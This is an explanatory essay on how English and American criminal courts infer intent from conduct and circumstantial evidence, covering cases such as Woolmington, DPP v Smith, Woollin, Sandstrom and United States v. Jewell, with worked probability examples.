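# How criminal courts infer intent from conduct and circumstantial evidence

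## Mental elements of crimes and how they are proved

In criminal law, *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind") is the mental state that the definition of a crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Most serious crimes require both *mens rea* and a prohibited act or omission, the *actus reus*. Witnesses cannot observe a mental state as they can an act, so prosecutors prove it indirectly, from what the accused did, said and knew. Over several centuries, judges have developed rules about which inferences jurors may draw from this evidence and how sure they must be to convict.

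*Woolmington v. DPP* (1935), a judgment of the House of Lords, then the highest court in England, describes a shooting in Somerset that shows how much can depend on mental state alone. Reginald Woolmington was a 21-year-old farm labourer whose 17-year-old wife, Violet, had left him to live with her mother. Eighteen days later, on the morning of 10 December 1934, he took an old gun from his employer's barn, sawed off its barrels, loaded it with the only two cartridges there and dropped the barrel ends and the hacksaw into a brook. He hung the gun under his coat on wire flex, cycled to her mother's house and asked Violet whether she was coming back. Her aunt, next door, heard voices, a slammed door and a shot, and then saw him ride away. Woolmington told the jury that he had meant to frighten Violet by threatening to kill himself, and that the gun went off as he brought it out to show her.

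He never denied that his gun killed Violet, so the remaining question was his state of mind. Under present English law, as set out in *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance for prosecutors, he committed murder if he fired intending to kill her or do her grievous bodily harm. Without that intent, the killing could still be manslaughter, for instance if he deliberately did something unlawful that any sober and reasonable person would realise must put her at risk of some harm. If the gun went off without any crime or gross carelessness on his part, her death was an accident. Intent differs from motive, which is the reason someone wants a result. The prosecution need not prove motive, but it can be evidence of intent.

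### The grades of culpability

The clearest scale of guilty mental states is in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Its provisions on culpability have been its most important legacy, according to England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, and England counts twenty-five states whose own provisions show their influence. Section 2.02 of the Code defines four grades. Where the crime involves a result, such as a death, they are these:

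- A person acts purposely if causing the result is his "conscious object". A man fires at his wife because he wants her dead.
- He acts knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause the result, whether or not he wants it. A man shoots out the lock of a door while he knows that his wife is leaning against the other side.
- He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result. A man waves a loaded gun in front of his wife, aware that it may go off.
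- He acts negligently if he is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it. A man points a gun that he has carelessly assumed to be empty.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Knowledge can also apply to an existing fact rather than a result, and many crimes depend on such facts. For example, a person who carries a package of drugs acts knowingly with respect to its contents if he is aware of what they are.

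Under the Code, proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, and proof of either satisfies a requirement of recklessness. If a statute names no mental state, the prosecution must normally prove at least recklessness. A purpose can be conditional. If Woolmington had set out to shoot Violet unless she agreed to come home, the Code would normally treat him as having the purpose to kill, even though she could have saved herself by agreeing.

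The distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most for proof. A jury can find negligence by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have noticed, but purpose, knowledge and recklessness require a finding about the defendant's actual state of mind.

Small differences in the wording of that finding can decide a case. *Artificial Guilt*, published by Just Security, recounts how they did so in the California prosecution *People v. Knoller*. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs, one or both of which killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. People had repeatedly warned her that the dogs were dangerous, the dogs had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control about thirty times, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge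 ordered a new trial on that charge because he thought murder required her to know that death was highly probable. An appeal court reversed him and held that conscious disregard of a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court took a position between them, requiring her to be aware that her conduct endangered someone's life. The warnings and earlier incidents were the same under all three standards, but they are far better evidence that she knew of the danger than that she knew death was probable.

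English lawyers distinguish direct from oblique intention. Direct intention, which the Code calls purpose, means acting in order to bring about a result. Oblique intention means acting without that aim but foreseeing that the result is virtually certain. A London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA) summary of *R v MD* (2004) describes the jury direction on oblique intention as a way to fill a gap in rare cases, where a defendant had no purpose of killing or seriously injuring anyone but appreciated that death or serious injury was virtually certain. The man who shoots out the lock therefore has knowledge under the Code and may have intention under English law. In the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely", so American and English lawyers may mean different states of mind by "intent".

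### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Direct evidence, if the jurors believe it, proves a fact without further inference. A witness who says she saw the defendant pull the trigger gives direct evidence of that act. Circumstantial evidence proves a fact only through a further inference. Violet's aunt gave circumstantial evidence of who fired, since she heard the shot and saw Woolmington leave but never saw the gun. Circumstantial evidence can be stronger than direct evidence, because an eyewitness may be lying or mistaken and a set of circumstances may leave little room for doubt.

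The only possible direct evidence of a mental state is the person's own account of it. Woolmington gave two accounts. When the police arrested him that evening, he told them he wanted to say nothing "except I done it", and that he supposed it was jealousy. In the witness box he swore that it was a pure accident. A defendant has an obvious reason to give the innocent version in court. But the remark to the police is not conclusive either, because a man who blames himself for a death may say that he "done it" without meaning that he did it on purpose. The jurors could only test both accounts against the rest of the evidence, all of which was circumstantial.

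Massachusetts judges use a model instruction, *Instruction 3.120 Intent* (2009), to tell jurors that nobody can look directly into another person's mind, but that people decide every day from the actions of others what their state of mind is. The jurors may therefore consider the defendant's actions and words and all the surrounding circumstances. The commentary cites a long line of Massachusetts decisions for the point that circumstantial evidence is the usual way to prove intent.

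The English Court of Appeal treated intention as a fact in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a civil case about fraud. Its reasoning counts against the view that intent is only a label that jurors attach to conduct they condemn. The directors of a company had borrowed money from the public through a prospectus that said the loan would be used to improve the company's buildings, buy horses and vans and develop a supply of fish. They actually needed it to pay pressing debts. Their lawyers argued that the prospectus had only stated an intention, and that a lender could not sue over an intention that came to nothing. Lord Justice Bowen answered that what a person intends is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". He conceded that intent is very difficult to prove, but on his view a finding about it is either right or wrong, even when nobody can check it.

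### The structure of the inference

The judges in *Edgington* also had to make several findings about what people had been thinking, and they made them the same way criminal courts do. Each inference combines observed conduct with a generalisation about how people behave to reach a conclusion about the particular person.

The directors had discussed the company's debts at board meetings (conduct). People who raise a loan just after discussing debts that are about to fall due usually want it for those debts (generalisation). So these directors wanted the loan for the debts (conclusion). Lord Justice Cotton reasoned in the same way in the directors' favour. They had lent the company their own money, and people do not usually lend to a business they expect to fail, so they must have believed that the company would do well. Bowen applied the method to the lender, who had sworn that the prospectus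 influenced him. Bowen said that anyone about to lend money first asks what it is for, and that this lender would be "unlike the rest of his race" if the answer had made no difference to him.

An inference about intent is only as good as the generalisation behind it. Bowen stated his, but the generalisation usually goes unstated. In Woolmington's case, the parties could agree on nearly everything he did and still reach opposite conclusions. The prosecution could argue that he would have left the gun empty if he had only wanted to frighten someone. The defence could answer that a man who wants his wife to believe he is about to shoot himself loads the gun, which is more or less the explanation Woolmington gave. He also sawed off the barrels. The prosecution could say that men who shorten a gun generally intend to use it on somebody, and the defence that a man planning a dramatic threat has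 to get the gun into the house under his coat. More detail about the sawing would not help the jurors choose between these explanations. They need to know how people in that position behave, and they have to supply most of that knowledge themselves.

Better knowledge of how people behave can change what readers infer from the same facts. Dyer (2025), in *The Golden Thread of Woolmington*, applies to the case the form that police in England and Wales now use to assess risk to victims of domestic abuse. Violet's mother testified that Woolmington had often hit Violet, had tried to strangle her and had locked her in the house. According to Dyer, a letter he wrote indicated a plan to kill Violet and then himself, although the parties disputed whether he wrote it before or after the shooting. Violet had also recently left him, and he had talked of suicide, both of which researchers associate with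 domestic homicide. Dyer concludes that officers today would have rated the risk to Violet as at least medium. A reader who knows this research would see the suicide threat as a warning sign, whereas a juror in 1935 might have thought it meant he planned to kill himself instead of Violet.

Risk forms improve on guesswork, but they need to be used with care. Dyer cites a figure that 77 per cent of domestic homicides happen at separation, which does not show what proportion of separations end in homicide. Her other figures suggest how different the two proportions can be. About 2.3 million people in England and Wales experienced domestic abuse in a recent year, while police chiefs counted 80 killings by intimate partners over a period of similar length. A risk form also serves a different purpose from a verdict. An officer who wrongly rates a husband as dangerous triggers unnecessary protection,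 whereas a jury that made the same mistake in 1935 could have had him hanged.

### The likelihood ratio

A simple piece of probability theory makes it easier to say how much a given fact should count. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if the accused had the mental state in question, divided by its probability if he did not:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if he had the intent) ÷ P(evidence, if he did not)

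A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely whether or not the defendant had the intent, so it is useless for proving intent even if it looks incriminating. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports intent, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

The value of the sawn-off barrels as evidence of intent depends on the innocent explanation that the jurors compare with guilt, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 60 in 100 men who set out to shoot their wives with a long gun would first shorten it, and that 40 in 100 men who set out to stage a suicide threat would do the same, because they also need to hide the gun. The ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, which is weak evidence. Now suppose the defendant instead claims that he was on his way to shoot rooks and had merely called at the house. If 1 in 100 such men would have sawn off the barrels, the ratio is 60 ÷ 1, or 60, even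 though the conduct is identical. This difference is easy to miss if one asks only whether the conduct fits guilt.

The odds of intent are updated by multiplying the prior odds, which are based on the other evidence, by the ratio. If the prior odds are even, a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of intent from 50 to 60 per cent, and a ratio of 60 raises it to about 98 per cent. If the prior odds are 100 to 1 against intent, a ratio of 60 raises the probability only to about 38 per cent.

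A juror can add several pieces of evidence to the calculation in turn, but only if each provides something new. Woolmington sawed off the barrels and rigged the wire flex, both to hide the gun. A man who does one to hide a gun is likely to do the other, whatever he plans to do indoors, so a juror who treats them as two independent signs of murder largely counts the same fact twice.

### The burden and standard of proof

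Courts tell jurors which side must prove the mental state and how sure jurors must be of it, but do not ask them for such numbers.

At Woolmington's trial, the judge told the jury what he took to be settled law. Once the Crown had shown that Woolmington killed his wife, Violet, the killing was presumed to be murder unless he satisfied the jury that it was something less. An earlier jury had failed to agree, but this one convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. The presumption came from a 1762 textbook by the judge Sir Michael Foster, which later textbooks had copied. When the case reached the House of Lords, Viscount Sankey could find no earlier authority for it. He held that if the prosecution proves that a conscious act of the defendant killed someone, and nothing else appears in the case, the jury "may, not must" find murder. The prosecution bears the burden of proving malicious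 intention throughout, apart from the defence of insanity and any exceptions made by Parliament. A defendant who says the killing was an accident does not have to prove it, and is entitled to an acquittal if the evidence as a whole leaves a reasonable doubt.

The Lords could not say that a properly directed jury would inevitably have convicted, so they quashed the conviction. English law at the time did not allow a retrial, and Dyer objects that Violet got no justice at all. The objection is persuasive about what happened to Violet but less so as an argument against the rule, because if a retrial had been available, a second jury could have weighed the same evidence under the correct burden of proof.

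In the United States, the standard of proof in criminal cases has a constitutional basis. In *In re Winship* (1970), a New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge applied the civil standard, under which a fact need only be more probable than not, and accepted that the proof might not have met the criminal standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to constitute the crime. Those facts include intent when it is part of the crime's definition.

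Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, explained why the standard should be so high. A judge or jury can only form a belief about what probably happened, and will sometimes be wrong. A higher standard means fewer convictions of innocent people but more acquittals of guilty ones, so the choice of standard depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. Harlan gave no figures, but his argument can be put in numbers. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a court should convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it should convict only when the odds of guilt are better than ten to one, or about 91 per cent. With the invented numbers above and even odds to start from, the sawn-off barrels give a probability of 60 per cent against a man who said he was staging a suicide threat. That would be enough for a civil claim but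 well short of what a criminal conviction requires.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025), jurors may rely on circumstantial evidence to find intent only if they are convinced beyond reasonable doubt of each fact essential to that conclusion. If the case against Woolmington had rested on his letter, a jury under this instruction would have had to be sure that he wrote it before the shooting. The generalisation that links such facts to intent is harder to hold to this standard, because usually nobody testifies about how often, for example, men who load a gun mean to fire it.

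## Inferring intention from foreseeable consequences

Courts rely heavily on the generalisation that people usually intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do. A man who fires a gun into someone's chest from a metre away almost always means to kill or badly injure the victim, and jurors can infer this without expert evidence. The generalisation is less reliable when harm was likely but the defendant may have been thinking about something else, such as getting away. Judges have also disagreed about its legal force, with some offering it to jurors as a rule of thumb and others telling them that the law requires them to apply it.

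### From the act to the intention

The House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960) is the leading English example of how the inference can go wrong. On 2 March 1960, Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich, London, with stolen scaffolding clips in his car. While he was stopped in traffic, Police Constable Leslie Meehan, who knew him, came to the window and told him to pull over. Smith began to do so, then accelerated. Meehan clung to the car for about 130 yards as it zigzagged up the road. His body hit three oncoming cars before he fell under a fourth, and he died of his injuries. Smith dumped the clips in a side street and came back. When arrested, he said he had not meant to kill Meehan but had not wanted him "to find the gear".

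The prosecution accepted that he had not meant to kill Meehan, and argued that he had intended to do him grievous (really serious) bodily harm, which is enough for murder. To get from the driving to that intention, a juror has to settle four things:

- What Smith did, and what he knew about the circumstances. He said that he had not realised Meehan was still holding on, and that the car swerved because of the weight in the back. If so, he made an error of fact and had no idea that his driving endangered Meehan.
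- What an ordinary person who knew the circumstances would foresee. This depends on details such as the car's speed, which witnesses put at anything from 20 to 60 miles an hour. Jurors also know that Meehan died, which can make his death seem more predictable than it was.
- What Smith himself foresaw. He said that he was frightened and that it all happened too quickly for him to think. Panic, drink or mental disorder can stop a person from noticing what others would notice, and a child may not yet know it. Someone with unusual beliefs may foresee something else entirely. For example, a man who gives a sick relative a poisonous herb because he thinks it is a cure foresees a recovery.
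- What Smith intended. Even if he saw that Meehan would probably be badly hurt, he may have been trying only to escape. A person who foresees a risk of harm and takes it anyway may be reckless without intending the harm.

Small doubts about these questions combine into a larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a juror is certain what Smith did and thinks it 90 per cent likely that he foresaw serious harm. She also thinks that 90 per cent of drivers who foresaw it and kept going would have intended it. Assuming Smith could not have intended harm he didn't foresee, the probability that he intended it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. That is below the 91 per cent needed to convict if a wrongful conviction is treated as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

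### The ordinary person's foresight

The trial judge told the jury to ask whether Smith "must as a reasonable man have contemplated" that serious harm was likely. If so, they could attribute to him an intention to cause serious harm, even if he only wanted to shake Meehan off. The jury convicted him of capital murder, and the judge sentenced him to death. The Court of Criminal Appeal substituted manslaughter and a ten-year sentence. It held that the jury should have decided whether Smith himself realised, in the ten seconds or so he had, how likely serious injury was.

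The House of Lords unanimously restored the murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir held that once jurors are satisfied that an accountable adult deliberately did something unlawful to someone, it does not matter what he foresaw or whether he thought about the result. They need only ask what an ordinary, responsible man would have contemplated as the natural and probable result. Only insanity, diminished responsibility or incapacity to form an intent could rebut the presumption that he intended that result. Smith's panic was therefore irrelevant to whether he was guilty of murder.

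Kilmuir worried that otherwise a defendant would escape a murder conviction whenever the jury thought he might not have considered the consequences. But that result seems acceptable, since he could still be guilty of manslaughter, as the Court of Criminal Appeal had found Smith to be.

The older cases that Kilmuir discussed show how much his rule could change a verdict. In *R v Philpot* (1912), a man had strangled his wife in a fit of temper. The foreman told the judge that the jury were "unanimously and emphatically of opinion" that the man had not realised the consequences at the time. The judge replied that a man is held to intend the consequences of his act and asked them to reconsider, and they found him guilty of murder. In *R v Vamplew* (1862), by contrast, where a girl of thirteen was charged with poisoning a baby about ten weeks old, the judge told jurors that nobody could commit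 murder without being conscious that the act was likely to cause death. Kilmuir explained *Vamplew* as a case about the girl's age, but her age mattered because a child may not foresee what an adult would, and an adult in a panic may also fail to foresee it.

Parliament reversed *Smith* in section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. A court or jury is no longer "bound in law to infer" that a defendant intended or foresaw a result only because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. It must decide from all the evidence whether he did, drawing whatever inferences seem proper. The word "only" means that a jury may still draw this inference as a matter of common sense. A jury today could still conclude that Smith must have known what would happen to a man clinging to a swerving car, but it would first have to consider Smith's panic.

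### How certain the defendant must have been

Section 8 requires jurors to determine what the defendant foresaw, but it does not specify how likely he must have thought the harm was for it to count as intended. English judges spent the next three decades on that question. It arises only for oblique intention, where the harm was a side effect of what the defendant was trying to do.

The House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) includes a history of these attempts. In *R v Hyam* (1974), Mrs Hyam had set fire to the house of her rival in love. The rival escaped unharmed, but the fire killed her children. A judge in the later House of Lords case *R v Moloney* pointed out that Mrs Hyam's malice was directed only at the rival. The trial judge told the jury to convict if Mrs Hyam knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The Lords upheld the conviction by three to two, but the majority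 could not agree on a test. One judge required foresight that harm was highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious risk.

In *Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge raised the threshold, saying that the foreseen probability must be "little short of overwhelming". But he also suggested asking jurors whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. Neither question mentions probability. In *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), a judge put both questions to a jury trying two striking miners. They had pushed a concrete block from a bridge onto a road where a taxi was taking another miner to work, and the block killed the driver. They said they meant only to block the road and frighten the miner. The jury convicted them of murder, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the Lords agreed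 that the questions were misleading. Lord Scarman said that jurors need to know that the more probable a consequence was, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it, and that if he foresaw it, he is more likely to have intended it.

The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Ransford Delroy Nedrick* (1986) turned this into a direction that judges could use. The prosecution said that Nedrick, who had a grudge against a woman called Viola Foreshaw, poured paraffin through her letterbox at night and lit it. Her twelve-year-old son Lloyd died in the fire. Nedrick told the police that he had wanted "Just to wake her up and frighten her", but at trial he denied starting the fire. The trial judge had used the "highly probable" test, so the Court of Appeal replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, proposed a direction for the rare cases where the jury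 needs more than a simple instruction to decide whether the defendant intended to kill or seriously injure. Before jurors may infer that intention, they must be sure that the defendant's actions made death or serious injury "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)", and that he realised it.

Lord Lane said that a defendant who did not appreciate that death or serious harm was likely cannot have intended it. That is reasonable when the harm is a side effect of what the defendant was trying to do, but wrong when the harm was the aim. A poor marksman who shoots at an enemy from half a mile away may expect to miss and still intend to kill him. The direction therefore makes sense only where the defendant may not have been trying to cause such harm.

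In *Woollin*, a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to cause serious injury. The trial judge first directed the jury to consider whether the father had appreciated that serious injury was virtually certain, but after an overnight break told them that they could convict him of murder if he had appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter because the second direction blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

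The House of Lords approved the virtual certainty test even though a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of a bomb disposal team might not be guilty of murder under it, because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn answered that the terrorist could still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence. This deals well with the concern about punishment, but some people will still think "manslaughter" is the wrong name for the crime.

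### Intention or only evidence of it

The law still leaves some doubt about whether a person who foresees a virtually certain result intends it, or whether foresight is only evidence of intention. Lord Steyn seemed to treat it as a definition when he summarised *Nedrick* as holding that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". He also replaced the word "infer" in the direction with "find". But under the direction, jurors still may not find intention *unless* the defendant foresaw a virtual certainty. On its face, this sets a minimum and does not oblige them to find intention once it is met. The commentary *Woollin: more on foresight and all that* traces a similar tension back to *Moloney*, in which Lord Bridge treated foresight as mere evidence but made an exception for results foreseen as a "moral certainty".

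According to an LCCSA summary, the Court of Appeal considered in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) whether foresight of a virtually certain death amounts to intent or is only evidence of it. A group of young men robbed a man outside a club, came across him again and threw him off a bridge into a wide river. He could not swim, and drowned. One of the group testified that the victim had told them he could not swim before they threw him in. The trial judge had treated foresight of virtually certain death as sufficient proof of intent. The Court of Appeal held that this went too far, since the law had "not yet reached a definition" in those terms, but it upheld the convictions. It could not see how a jury could fail to find that the attackers intended his death if they knew he was virtually certain to drown and had no intention of saving him. At that level of certainty, the court said, there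 was "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence and a rule of law.

Calling foresight mere evidence leaves it unclear what it is evidence of. A dentist who drills a tooth without anaesthetic knows that it will hurt, but nobody would infer that he is drilling to cause pain. If the prosecution accepts that a defendant did not want the harm, as it did in *Woollin*, jurors who find intention are using a wider concept of intention that includes side effects the person knew he would cause, rather than discovering a hidden aim.

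Lord Bridge tried to make this wider concept intuitive with the example of a man fleeing pursuers who boards a plane at London Airport, knowing it is going to Manchester. The man intends to travel to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. The example is less helpful than it looks because flying to Manchester is how the man escapes, whereas Lloyd Foreshaw's death did nothing to help Nedrick frighten Lloyd's mother.

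The evidential reading has the practical advantage of leaving jurors some room for mercy. Suppose a father trapped at the top of a burning building throws his baby from the window, knowing that the fall is virtually certain to kill her but that the fire certainly will. If foresight of a virtual certainty *is* intention, he intends to kill her and needs a separate defence, but if it is only evidence of intention, the jurors can decide that he did not intend to kill her. *R v Steane* (1947), which Kilmuir dismissed in *Smith* as a "very special case", raised a similar problem. The defendant, charged with doing acts likely to assist the enemy with intent to assist the enemy, said that he had acted under duress to save his wife and children. Lord Goddard held that he was entitled to an acquittal if the jury doubted that he had that intent.

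On balance, the definition is more coherent, and separate defences seem a more honest way to deal with the father than stretching the meaning of "intent". Ordinary usage is unlikely to settle the matter, because in experiments people's willingness to call a side effect intentional depends partly on whether it was harmful.

### Presumptions in American courts

American judges treated the *Smith* problem as a constitutional one. Some state courts had already limited the presumption. In *People v. Snyder* (1940), the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction for attempted murder because the judge had told jurors that a person is presumed to intend the natural, probable and usual consequences of his acts. Attempted murder requires a specific intent to kill, and the court held that prosecutors must prove that intent as a fact. But it left the presumption in place for completed homicides,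 so a defendant had less protection if the victim died.

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a completed homicide in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom confessed to killing Annie Jessen, and Montana charged him with deliberate homicide, which required proof that he had caused her death "purposely or knowingly". His lawyer admitted the killing but used testimony from two court-appointed mental health experts to argue that Sandstrom had a personality disorder, made worse by alcohol, and had not killed her purposely or knowingly. Over the lawyer's objection, the judge told the jurors that the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The jury convicted Sandstrom.

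Montana's lawyers offered two harmless readings of this instruction. Perhaps it only permitted the jurors to infer intent, or perhaps it required them to find intent only if Sandstrom produced no evidence to the contrary. The justices answered that nobody had told the jurors either of these things. Following *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), they looked at the words the jurors had actually heard and asked how a reasonable juror could have understood them. Since "presume" ordinarily means to suppose something true without proof, a juror could have taken the instruction in either of two stricter ways:

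- As a conclusive presumption. Once the prosecution proved a voluntary act and its ordinary consequences, the jurors had to find intent, whatever the experts had said. This would take the decision on intent away from the jury and relieve the prosecution of proving it. The Court had already rejected a conclusive presumption of intent in *Morissette v. United States* (1952).
- As a presumption that shifted the burden of proof. The jurors had to find intent unless Sandstrom persuaded them otherwise. This would make a defendant disprove part of the crime, when the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every part beyond reasonable doubt.

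The Court could not tell which reading the jurors had adopted, so it unanimously held the instruction unconstitutional. The judge had also reminded the jurors that the prosecution bore the burden of proof, but this did not fix the problem, because a juror could have thought that the presumption was how the prosecution met its burden.

In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether it was enough that a Georgia judge had told jurors the presumption could be rebutted. A prisoner trying to escape had gone to a house with a stolen pistol and demanded the resident's car key. The resident slammed the front door, and the pistol fired through it and killed him. The prisoner said it was an accident. The judge had also told the jury that a person "will not be presumed to act with criminal intention", as the Court's *Tucker v. Kemp* (1987) records. The Court still held the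 instruction unconstitutional. A juror who hears that a presumption may be rebutted is likely to expect the defendant to rebut it.

Judges may still tell jurors about the generalisation if they leave the jurors free to reject it. *Instruction 3.120 Intent*, the Massachusetts model jury instruction, calls it reasonable to infer that a person ordinarily intends the natural and probable consequences of his intentional acts. The table shows the instruction's next sentence beside the one from *Sandstrom*.

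| | Forbidden (Montana) | Permitted (Massachusetts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the judge says | "The law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts." | "You may draw such an inference, unless there is evidence that convinces you otherwise." |
| If the defence offers no evidence about intent | Jurors may think they have to find intent | Jurors may find intent but need not |
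| If experts describe a mental disorder | Jurors may think it is irrelevant, or that the defendant has to prove its effect | Jurors weigh it with everything else |

*Instruction 3.240 Presumption* (2009), a companion note for Massachusetts judges, advises them to avoid the word "presumption" when they mean a permissible inference, even if the statute itself uses it. But a juror who hears the permitted wording "unless there is evidence that convinces you otherwise" could still conclude that the defendant has to do the convincing, which is the mistake the Supreme Court was trying to prevent. The judge's reminder that the prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt should reduce this risk, but the *Sandstrom* jurors had a similar reminder.

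### Whether "may infer" changes what jurors do

Justice Rehnquist joined the decision in *Sandstrom* but doubted that this jury had noticed the difference lawyers see between "infer" and "presume". Researchers could test whether jurors notice it by giving mock jurors the same case with "presumes", "may infer" or no instruction at all, and comparing their verdicts. The U.S. Supreme Court did not rely on such an experiment and did not need one, because its test was how a reasonable juror *could* have understood the words.

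The case reports contain some indirect evidence of how these instructions affect jurors. *Philpot* shows that a strong statement of the presumption can change a verdict. The jurors announced that the defendant had not realised the consequences, then convicted him of murder after the judge directly corrected them on that point. Jurors are much less likely to notice one verb in a long set of instructions, especially if the judge mixes inference with presumption. It is hard to know how a juror would understand the instruction in the trial behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Johnson* (1983), where the judge said in a single sentence that intention "may be inferred" from conduct and that everyone is "conclusively presumed" to intend the natural and necessary consequences of his act.

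Jurors can also misunderstand much simpler words. McKeown, Keane and Stares (2026) report a survey on the English instruction that jurors must be "sure" of guilt, and warn of a serious risk that jurors take it to mean "absolutely certain". The survey suggests that judges should not assume jurors understand instructions as lawyers do, but it concerned the standard of proof and does not show how jurors understand "may infer".

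Telling jurors that they may infer intent from a person's actions probably changes little in ordinary cases, because they already do so. The ban on telling them that the law "presumes" intent is more valuable in cases like Sandstrom's, where the defence depends on the defendant being unlike an ordinary person and a conscientious juror might otherwise think the law forbids considering that difference.

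### The accomplice rule with the same name

The inference in *Smith* and *Sandstrom* concerns what a person intended by his own act. Lawyers also use "natural and probable consequences" for a different rule, which makes a person who helps with one crime guilty of a further crime by his companion, even if he did not intend it. Suppose two men burgle a house together and one stabs the owner. In the traditional American version, the other is guilty of the stabbing too if it was a reasonably foreseeable result of the burglary. The English version required him to have foreseen that his companion might do it.

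English law had a rule that could make an accomplice to one crime liable for a further crime committed by his partner. Professor Sir John Smith named it "parasitic accessory liability", and the UK Supreme Court, in *R v Jogee* (2016), traced it to a 1984 Privy Council decision, *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen*. *Jogee* curtailed the rule, so the accomplice's foresight of the further crime is now only evidence from which jurors may infer that he intended to assist or encourage it. California has curtailed its rule for murder, and prosecutors there generally have to prove the accomplice's own guilty state of mind instead of relying on his part in the original crime.

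## Deliberate ignorance as a substitute for knowledge

A drug courier is normally guilty only if he knew he was carrying drugs, which gives him a reason not to find out. Suppose a stranger offers a man money to drive a car across a border. The man strongly suspects it contains drugs but decides not to look, and customs officers search the car. He can truthfully tell the jury that he did not know what was in it. Accepting this as a defence would let smugglers protect their drivers by telling them nothing, but rejecting it means the court convicts him of knowing something he may never have learned.

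Courts in the United States and Canada usually treat willful blindness as knowledge. A person is willfully blind if he believes that a fact probably exists and deliberately avoids confirming it. A classic example is an innkeeper who stays out of his back room because he believes his guests are gambling there. Wilson's *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness* traces the idea to forgery cases in the early nineteenth century.

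### The courier in *Jewell*

The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. Charles Jewell and a friend drove from Los Angeles to Mexico. In a Tijuana bar, a man who gave his name only as "Ray" offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell accepted, and at the border a customs agent found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the back seat.

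According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He found nothing, so he assumed that "the people at the border wouldn't find anything either". At trial he admitted noticing a "void" in the trunk and not investigating it. His remark about the border could mean that the drugs were well hidden, or that his search had persuaded him there were none.

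The jury could have disbelieved Jewell altogether and concluded that he had planned to smuggle marijuana from the start. He and his friend could not properly account for about eleven hours of their trip, and the man living at the address where Jewell was supposed to leave the car had sold the car a year earlier. But the jurors might have believed the story about Ray and thought that Jewell chose not to look into the void. The trial judge told them that they could convict him in that case too, if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

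The appeal judges upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. Judge Browning, writing for the majority, argued that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. He also argued that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not completely certain of, so someone who is aware that a fact is highly probable can be said to know it. Browning rejected the suggestion that jurors could simply infer that couriers really knew, because he thought many couriers could honestly deny it, and jurors could then convict them only by misjudging the facts or ignoring the law.

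Judge Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented. Congress had made knowledge an element of the crime, and he did not think judges could replace it with another state of mind because they considered it equally bad. He preferred section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code. Under that section, a person knows that a fact exists if he is aware of a high probability that it does, unless he actually believes that it does not. Kennedy found three faults in the *Jewell* instruction by comparison:

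- It did not require Jewell to be aware of a high probability that there were drugs in the car. A child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico may deliberately take it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he has good reason to suspect drugs.
- It did not tell jurors to acquit Jewell if he actually believed that there were no drugs. They might have convicted him because a reasonable man would have searched more thoroughly.
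- It allowed them to convict him even if he was "not actually aware" of the drugs, so it made willful blindness an alternative to knowledge instead of part of its definition.

The majority agreed that the judge should have stated the first two points more directly, but thought that "solely and entirely" implied them. They reasoned that a person's ignorance can be entirely his own choice only if he already has facts that make the truth all but certain. Kennedy's child is a good counterexample, because he could open the package at any time, so his ignorance is entirely his own choice, yet he suspects nothing. The Ninth Circuit's later model instruction includes both points.

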